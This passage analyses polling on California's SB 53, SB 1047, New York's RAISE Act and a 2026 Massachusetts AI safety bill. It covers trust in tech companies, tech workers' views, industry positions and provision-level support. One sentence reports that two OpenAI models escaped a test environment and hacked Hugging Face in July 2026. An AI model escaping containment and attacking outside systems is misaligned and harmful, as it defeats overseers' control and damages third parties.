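Diffusion also tested whether arguments changed opinion, though not on anything in SB 53. After respondents rated several messages, including one from the industry's side, support for privacy rules rose from 81 to 86 percent and support for civil rights protections from 73 to 80 percent. The researchers' own messages outnumbered the industry's, so the test was more favorable to regulation than a campaign would be. Still, even the Hopeful Regulators gave the industry's message an average rating of 75 percent for convincingness.

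Mentioning competition with China, a common argument against regulating AI companies, had a larger effect. Respondents who called it important for America to advance AI outnumbered those who called it unimportant by 20 points, and by 35 points when the question included "before China does". A poll on SB 53 that mentioned China might well have found lower support than Carnegie did, although people who want America to advance AI before China does may still want safety plans.

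### What people worry about, and whether disclosure would reassure them

Fewer than half of Californians were worried about the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent. In the Carnegie survey, 38 percent named weapons risks among their main worries about AI. TechEquity found that 34 percent were concerned about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. The most common concerns it found were disinformation (59 percent) and three that SB 53 does not address: deepfakes (64 percent), loss of privacy (58 percent) and lower wages (55 percent).

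Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who had helped write the joint poll in 2024, told Transformer in early September 2025 that he doubted mandatory disclosures about how AI companies reduce biological risks would make the average American trust those companies more. He said people wanted government to deal with their concerns about AI, but "I don't think SB 53 is that bill."

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as "helping build public trust". Neither the Carnegie results on SB 53's requirements nor TechEquity's question about strong laws tested that claim. A pollster would have to ask whether people would trust a company more if it had to publish its safety plan, rather than whether the company should have to publish one.

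TechEquity's findings about trust in government make Ball's doubt plausible. Only 35 percent of respondents trusted the state government to control AI, and 59 percent did not. For the federal government, the figures were 32 and 64 percent. Many of the people SB 53 is supposed to reassure would first have to believe that the state offices in charge of it were independent of the industry. Focus group participants repeatedly said they doubted that their legislators were.

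People can support a law that doesn't address their biggest worry. In Carnegie's poll, 77 percent of respondents agreed with requiring tests and plans, but only 38 percent named weapons among their main concerns, so at least 39 percent must have agreed without naming them. Some of those respondents may have had deepfakes or job losses in mind when they agreed that companies should plan to prevent harm, in which case SB 53 would disappoint them. Ball said that, with no coherent federal policy on AI safety, the public's other priorities did not mean that the bill wasn't "worth doing".

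## Tech workers and voters who trust technology companies

AIPI's July 2024 poll on SB 1047 is the only published poll on these bills that reported the views of people who work in technology. They supported the bill by 64 percent to 17, compared with 59 percent to 20 among Californians as a whole. No published poll on SB 53 or the RAISE Act reported tech workers' views separately, so we don't know whether the narrower design of those bills changed their minds. If the 2024 figure is roughly right, few tech workers opposed even the broader SB 1047.

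### How much the 64 percent can bear

AIPI reported results separately for people who work in tech and people who don't, but it didn't define "tech" or state how many respondents were in each group. The label could cover people who train AI models, sell accounting software or run a hospital's computers. People who build frontier models are presumably a tiny part of the group.

The results themselves give a rough idea of its size. Seventy-one percent of tech workers supported the proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, compared with 51 percent of other respondents and 53 percent overall. If *s* is the share of tech workers in the weighted sample, then

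71 × *s* + 51 × (1 − *s*) = 53

and *s* is 10 percent. Rounding means it could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, but the answers to other questions narrow the range to between 8 and 14 percent, or about 80 to 140 people.

For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 64 percent would be 8 to 11 points. AIPI's stated margin for the whole poll was about 1.7 times that of a random sample of 1,000, so 13 to 18 points is more realistic for tech workers. Their support was 6 points higher than other respondents' (58 percent), which could easily be chance. The 47-point lead of supporters over opponents among tech workers is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is below 30 points even under the most pessimistic of these assumptions.

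| July 2024 question | Tech workers: support | Tech workers: oppose | Others: support | Others: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, after arguments from both sides | 64% | 17% | 58% | 20% |
| Cybersecurity, testing and risk management | 77% | 15% | 73% | 8% |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 73% | 11% | 70% | 9% |
| Safety measures for advanced models | 71% | 4% | 75% | 5% |
| Frontier Model Division | 71% | 8% | 51% | 13% |
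| Emergency shutdown capability | 70% | 10% | 74% | 6% |
| Cloud companies track who builds models | 65% | 17% | 58% | 10% |
| Tests for catastrophic capabilities | 60% | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| Public cloud computing platform | 53% | 17% | 54% | 10% |

(AIPI's *New Poll*, the press release for the survey, says that 60 percent of tech workers supported liability and 70 percent supported testing. Those are the figures for testing and shutdown capability.)

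Tech workers opposed six of the eight provisions more often than other respondents did, mostly because fewer of them were unsure. The largest difference in opposition was on compulsory tests for catastrophic capabilities, 23 percent against 9, which is about as large a gap as chance could produce. The 20-point difference in support for the regulator is slightly larger than chance would explain, but the largest of many differences usually looks more significant than it is.

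Taken at face value, these poll results are not evidence that SB 53 was designed to suit tech workers. The bill dropped the regulator and the liability rules, which more than 70 percent of them supported. They disliked compulsory testing most, though, and SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests.

Many of these respondents probably had no firm view of the bill. Sixty-four percent supported it and 64 percent wanted Newsom to sign it, but only 46 percent wanted their legislators to vote for it. The same people answered all three questions, so sampling error can't explain the 18-point drop. Nineteen percent said the bill was too aggressive, and 31 percent said it was not aggressive enough.

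### No second measurement

AIPI's announcements of its August and September 2024 polls include no figure for tech workers, and neither do the published results of the 2025 Carnegie and Beacon surveys. Even if the July poll had been repeated with a group of the same size, the margin of error on the change would have been about 19 to 25 points, so support would have had to rise from 64 percent to at least 83 percent before anyone could be confident that it had risen.

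In TechEquity's 2025 survey, "tech-savvy" adults were one of the few groups more excited than concerned about AI, along with younger men and residents of Orange County. The label was not based on their jobs, so the group is not a sample of tech workers.

In that survey, people who rated their own understanding of AI highly were less worried about its risks than other Californians but felt more strongly that government should regulate it. TechEquity's summary gives no figures for this, and people are poor judges of how much they know. Still, the finding fits the July 2024 result and is evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people hostile to regulating it.

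### Voters who trust the companies

Voters who trust the technology industry but don't work in it are a larger group of potential opponents. The Citrin Center and the Possibility Lab, both at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with POLITICO to survey 1,445 registered California voters between 28 July and 12 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. POLITICO's story on the results, which a blog reposted as *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025), reported that 58 percent of Republicans and 43 percent of Democrats would trust US technology companies to make good policy decisions about how AI should be developed and regulated.

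The sample included 807 Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents, according to a second story about the same poll, *Poll shows California policy influencers want harsher social media laws than voters* (2025). That leaves at most 638 Republicans, and probably far fewer. The margin of error on the 15-point difference between the parties is at least 5 points and perhaps 7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

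Amy Lerman, who directs the Possibility Lab, called it a "real cultural reversal", since Republicans had spent years accusing Silicon Valley of liberal bias. She linked it to the companies' new closeness to the Trump administration. Republicans trusted the federal government on AI at almost the same rate, 59 percent. If Lerman is right, some of this trust was loyalty to the president's side and is weak evidence of what these voters thought of safety plans.

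The 58 percent of Republicans who trusted companies to make good decisions did not necessarily oppose SB 53. The poll had no question about the bill, and people can trust companies and still want a law. In the same survey, 63 percent of Republicans supported labels on AI-generated images and deepfakes. If all Republicans answered both questions, at least 21 percent of them trusted the companies and wanted labels, which is more than a third of those who trusted the companies. Labelling is a different kind of rule from anything in SB 53, though it is also compulsory disclosure.

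The Carnegie Endowment found that Californians wanted industry to help write safety guidelines and government to require tests, with only a small partisan divide. In TechEquity's survey, even the Market Optimists, the group most excited about AI, preferred strong laws to trusting companies.

### Why another Berkeley poll found so little trust

A few weeks before the POLITICO survey, a different Berkeley centre, the Institute of Governmental Studies (IGS), published a poll that seems to contradict it. IGS asked more than 6,000 Californians how far they trusted various people and institutions to "act in the best interests of the California public". *Most California Voters Say Special Interests Have Too Much Influence on Policy* (Hayek, 2025) reports that 58 percent had no trust "at all" in tech companies and their leaders, while 4 percent had a lot. For business leaders in general, 46 percent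 had no trust at all.

At most 42 percent of respondents had any trust in the tech companies, including those who trusted them only "a little", one of the answers mentioned in Gulf Today's *For California a summer of discontent* (2025). That figure would be hard to reconcile with the other poll's 43 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans if both polls had asked the same question.

The IGS question was about motives, while the POLITICO question was closer to being about competence. A voter can think that OpenAI understands AI better than any legislator and still expect it to put its shareholders ahead of Californians. The IGS question also mentioned the companies' leaders, which may have made people think of Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. In the same IGS survey, 75 percent agreed that special-interest money had too much influence in Sacramento. If that question came first, it would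 have made people more suspicious.

National polls show how far the wording can move the answer.

*National AI Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, reports a November 2025 survey that asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted AI companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Twelve percent did, and 70 percent did not. Among Republicans, 18 percent trusted the companies and 58 percent distrusted them. California's Republicans may differ from Republicans elsewhere, but almost certainly not by enough to close that 40-point gap.

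In June, Tech Oversight Project (2025) asked 541 registered voters whom they trusted most to make decisions about technology policy, including AI. When they had to choose one, 7 percent chose big tech executives.

| Poll | Respondents | What they were asked to trust companies or executives to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO, Citrin Center and Possibility Lab | California registered voters | Make good policy decisions about AI | 58% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats trust them |
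| Berkeley IGS | Californians | Act in the public's best interests | 4% "a lot", 58% not "at all" |
| Demand Progress | Likely voters, national | Adequately prioritise safety | 12% trust, 70% distrust |
| Tech Oversight Project | Registered voters, national | Decide technology policy, compared with federal or state government | 7% trust executives most |

The Demand Progress question is the most relevant of the four to SB 53, because the law exists to check whether companies are taking safety seriously. Its results suggest that few voters of either party would oppose the law because they already trust the companies with safety. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats in both polls that reported the two parties separately, so the party difference is probably real, though its size depends on the question.

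### Where the companies and trade groups stood

The industry's organisations were more divided than its workers appear to have been, and SB 53's narrower design did make a difference to them. Anthropic, which had never fully endorsed SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and soon outdated, and that SB 53 could go even further.

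In its letter to the Assembly, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates" and argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic had a commercial reason to support the bill as well as a public-spirited one. It already published most of what SB 53 requires, so the law would require little extra work from it and would hold its rivals to the same commitments.

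The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 53's opponents in September. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association and two other business groups opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association would drop their opposition if legislators amended it. The Insights Association, which represents market research firms, including pollsters, took the same position. Some of these positions may have been out of date, because the latest amendments were less than a week old.

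In a joint letter, the Chamber, TechNet and the computer industry group said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They said that 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident, that reports to the state could expose trade secrets or help hackers, and that existing law already protected whistleblowers. They also objected that the bill's main duties applied only to companies with large revenues, since a small developer could also build a dangerous model. The groups called this objection consistent with their position on SB 1047, but in its 2024 poll the Chamber had warned voters about fines on small startups.

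In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept two commitments it had already made, one federal and one European, in place of California's requirements. OpenAI (2025) argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. It compared the danger to the effects of California's environmental review law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. The final bill met a small part of OpenAI's request by letting the state accept federal rules as a substitute if they were at least as strict.

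A year later, OpenAI wanted California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked for a requirement to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, before release.

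In New York, industry groups had attacked the June version of the RAISE Act, but the agreed rewrite got a warmer reception. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, called alignment with California's law "a positive step" because companies would face fewer conflicting state rules. It did not say whether New York had needed a law.

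### Did respondents know any of this?

Only the September 2024 poll that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote with Dean Ball is known to have told respondents who was on each side of a bill. AIPI's summary of that question named no AI developer. AIPI's August 2024 poll tested changes that Anthropic wanted, but the announcement, which named the company, doesn't show whether respondents heard the name. In 2025, neither Carnegie's questions about safety requirements nor TechEquity's question offering a choice between laws and trust mentioned a company's position on SB 53. Beacon's question on the RAISE Act is unpublished, and Shelter's description of the bill names no company or trade group.

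It isn't clear whether telling voters where the companies stood on SB 53 would have raised or lowered support for it. Few voters trust AI companies on safety, so hearing that trade groups opposed the bill might have raised support. Hearing that Anthropic endorsed it might have reassured Republicans who worry about burdens on business, or convinced others that the law was too weak. A pollster could have tested this by giving the information to a random half of the sample.

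## Two 2026 polls on laws of the same kind

No published 2025 poll measured what Californians wanted to happen to SB 53 once it was law, or how voters in either state viewed incident reports and fines separately. Two mid-2026 polls came closer. In a Republican-held district in California, 56 percent of voters wanted Congress to keep the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. In Massachusetts, where legislators were considering a bill much like SB 53, fines were the least popular of nine provisions, though 77 percent of voters supported them.

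### Should Congress weaken California's laws?

In May 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who represents California's 23rd congressional district, was negotiating a federal AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Critics expected the bill to override state laws. The Tech Oversight Project, which was campaigning against the bill, commissioned Public Policy Polling to survey 866 voters in Obernolte's district on 14 and 15 May, 90 percent of them by text message and the rest by landline. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) describes the respondents as likely voters and gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, the figure for a simple random sample of that size. The full results, Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026), describe them as likely *primary* voters, who are usually older and fewer than November voters.

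Respondents read that Obernolte had written federal legislation that would "weaken or water down" the state's existing laws against "AI's most dangerous harms". The examples of harm were "massive loss to human life", biological weapons and chemical weapons. Respondents then chose whether Congress "should weaken these laws" or "should keep them". Fifty-six percent said Congress should keep them, 16 percent said it should weaken them and 29 percent were not sure.

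The question didn't name SB 53 or mention safety plans, incident reports or fines. Anyone who had never heard of the law had to rely on the pollster's description of it as protecting people from mass death. Given that description, it is a little surprising that 44 percent did not choose to keep it.

The description "weaken" was also contested, and nobody outside the negotiations could read the bill when the poll was taken. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the text came out on 4 June, three weeks after the poll. The bill would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but it would also have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans. Its penalties went up to $1 million a day, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Trahan's office said the bill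 would "federalize" the Californian, New York and Illinois laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposed the bill, replied that it would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling.

A balanced question would have included arguments from Representative Jay Obernolte's side. In his announcement of the draft, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), a Republican co-sponsor warned that fifty different state laws could make America fall behind China. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators had cut from SB 53.

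Even with fairer wording, voters could oppose a rollback without having supported the original bill. People often prefer to keep an existing law, even one they would not have voted for. A Californian might also want Congress to stay out of the state's business on any subject. Conversely, someone who likes SB 53 might welcome a federal law to replace it, and the poll offered no answer that fit that view.

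Naming Obernolte also makes the result harder to interpret. Respondents had just said whether they approved of President Trump and whether they liked Obernolte (42 percent did, 29 percent did not). A Democrat who dislikes him had a reason to say "keep" without any view on AI, and a Republican who likes him had a reason to say "weaken" or "not sure". These effects could partly cancel out in the total, but they would widen the gap between the parties. Names can affect answers on this subject, since the supporters' lead fell by 11 points when AIPI's jointly written poll in 2024 told respondents who was on each side of SB 1047.

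Public Policy Polling did not report the answers by party, but its sample was 41 percent Republican, 35 percent Democratic and 24 percent independent, and 55 percent had voted for Trump in 2024. Even if all of the 16 percent who wanted to weaken the laws were Republicans, they would be about 39 percent of the Republicans (16 / 41). So most Republicans in the sample did not choose to weaken the laws, though many may have been unsure. Similarly, 56 percent wanted to keep the laws, and only 45 percent had not voted for Trump. At least 11 points of that support therefore came from Trump voters, which is at least a fifth of them.

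In a companion poll on 19 and 20 May, 63 percent of 637 likely voters in Trahan's Democratic-held district opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). The 7-point difference between the districts slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 5 points, but it is small for places with such different politics. If the second questionnaire named Trahan as the first named Obernolte, though, the majority in each district heard that its own representative was behind the bill, which could have brought the two results closer together.

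In Obernolte's district, 43 percent of voters polled said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who weakened "potentially life-saving AI guardrails", and 53 percent said the same about a candidate who weakened laws protecting children from chatbots. Almost equal shares opposed weakening each kind of law, but voters apparently cared more about the chatbot laws.

The poll is some evidence that SB 53 had not provoked a backlash among Republican-leaning Californians in 2025, since few of them wanted to weaken it even when they heard that their own congressman did. It doesn't show whether they would have supported the bill before it passed or preferred it to SB 1047. AI had also become a more pressing subject by the time of the poll. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Trahan attributed her support for a federal bill to the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with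 exceptional hacking abilities.

### Nine provisions in Massachusetts

The MassINC Polling Group interviewed 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts between 23 June and 1 July 2026. It drew names from the voter file rather than an opt-in panel, and reached people by phone, text and online. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.7 points after allowing for weighting, the same as for a random sample of about 700 people.

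Anthropic paid for the poll and had a direct interest in the result. State House News Service's *Poll: Voters Want Guardrails on Large AI Companies* (2026) reported that the company had endorsed the safety provisions, which the state House had dropped from an economic development bill. The Senate's version restored them. MassINC postponed the poll's release from 8 July to 20 July, four days after Senate Democrats published their proposals and two days before the scheduled debate.

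MassINC first asked about a package of rules that would require the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Attorney General, with penalties for violations. Seventy-five percent supported the package and 13 percent opposed it. The next question told respondents that New York and California already required safety plans and incident reports, and asked whether Massachusetts should do something similar. Seventy-nine percent said yes and 12 percent said no.

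That second question summarizes SB 53 and the final RAISE Act better than any question pollsters are known to have asked in California or New York in 2025. However, both results probably overstate support for the proposals. Respondents had just considered how likely AI was to enable chemical, biological or nuclear harm without regulation, and 82 percent had called serious risks likely. The only drawback they had read about was slower innovation, and 81 percent had heard little or nothing about the legislature's efforts.

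MassINC then asked about nine requirements in random order. The support totals in the table come from MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026). Some rows add up to one point more or less than 100 percent because of rounding.

| Requirement for big AI companies | Strongly support | Total support | Oppose | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
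| Report urgent safety problems within 24 hours if lives are at risk | 79% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Protect employees who report serious safety problems | 74% | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Update the safety plan at least once a year | 68% | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| Tell the Attorney General about serious problems within 15 days | 68% | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| Publicly explain how they handle major risks | 66% | 86% | 8% | 7% |
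| Publicly explain major changes to the safety plan | 64% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Check whether safety steps are working | 70% | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Regularly check whether AI systems could cause very serious harm | 70% | 84% | 9% | 6% |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | 56% | 77% | 11% | 12% |

The two reporting deadlines and the maximum fine are the same as in SB 53. The wording is mostly fair to the legislation but slightly exaggerates the duty to update plans. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, one version of the text, would require companies to review their plans every year but update them only "as appropriate".

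Support was 8 points lower for fines than for public explanations of changes to a safety plan. Opposition was only 3 points higher, and "don't know" responses were 5 points higher. The same people answered both questions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some respondents may have thought $1 million was too little for such large companies, so those who opposed the fine didn't necessarily oppose punishment.

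Voters supported disclosure and testing about equally. Support was 85 or 86 percent for the two public explanations and 84 or 85 percent for the two kinds of checks, though strong support was a few points higher for the checks. If voters preferred transparency to safety work, these results should have shown it.

Agreement bias probably raised all nine figures. Earlier in the survey, 23 percent had said that companies should be responsible for the safety of their own models "without government interference". Yet only 10 percent did not support compulsory 24-hour reports, so at least 13 percent of all respondents, more than half of that group, took both positions. They may have been agreeing with whatever sounded sensible, or they may not have thought of an emergency report as interference. For fines there is no such overlap to be sure of, because 23 percent did not support them and these could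 be the same people. (Respondents didn't agree to everything, though. A proposed state fund for AI companies and research had 50 percent support and 31 percent opposition.)

A separate regulator was more popular than the 2024 polling on SB 1047 might suggest. When respondents were asked who should enforce the rules if they passed, 39 percent chose a separate agency or commission, 33 percent the Attorney General and 13 percent the companies themselves. The question assumed the rules had passed, which probably made an agency seem less like an extra burden.

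### Republicans in the Massachusetts poll

The slides from the release event, Koczela (2026), in *How Massachusetts Sees AI*, give party results only as an average across the nine requirements. On average, 75 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of other voters were *strongly* in favour. The 19-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is well beyond chance. But it leaves out people who were somewhat in favour, so it isn't comparable with the party gaps in total support from the California and New York polls. (GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, mistakenly reported the 56 percent as average support among all respondents.)

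An average cannot show whether disclosure divided the parties less than fines did, but the crosstabs that MassINC published in a separate file may show the gap on each requirement. The totals also set some limits, because Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 31 percent of the sample. Even if everyone who didn't support the two public explanations was a Republican, a narrow majority of Republicans in the sample still supported each one. The same calculation gives a minimum of two thirds for 24-hour reports and only about a quarter for fines. Republican support for fines was very likely higher than that, but the totals establish a majority only for disclosure.

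In AIPI's July 2024 poll, the party gap was the same for liability as for general safety measures, so penalties may not divide the parties more either.

Massachusetts Republicans are an imperfect substitute for those in California or New York. Only 8.4 percent of the state's voters are enrolled as Republicans, according to Axios' *Poll findings that didn't make the front page* (2026), so most of MassINC's 31 percent must be independents who lean Republican, and they may well be less partisan than registered Republicans elsewhere. The overall level of support is also hard to apply to 2025, because the poll came a year later and 55 percent of its respondents were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The ranking of the provisions is more likely to hold in other states, because every respondent judged all nine in the same survey.

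That ranking covers only the parts of a fairly narrow law. MassINC did not ask about liability for catastrophes, a ban on releasing dangerous models or outside audits, which were the most contentious parts of SB 1047. But by September the Massachusetts Senate's proposal would have made developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supported the proposal, while OpenAI and Google opposed it.
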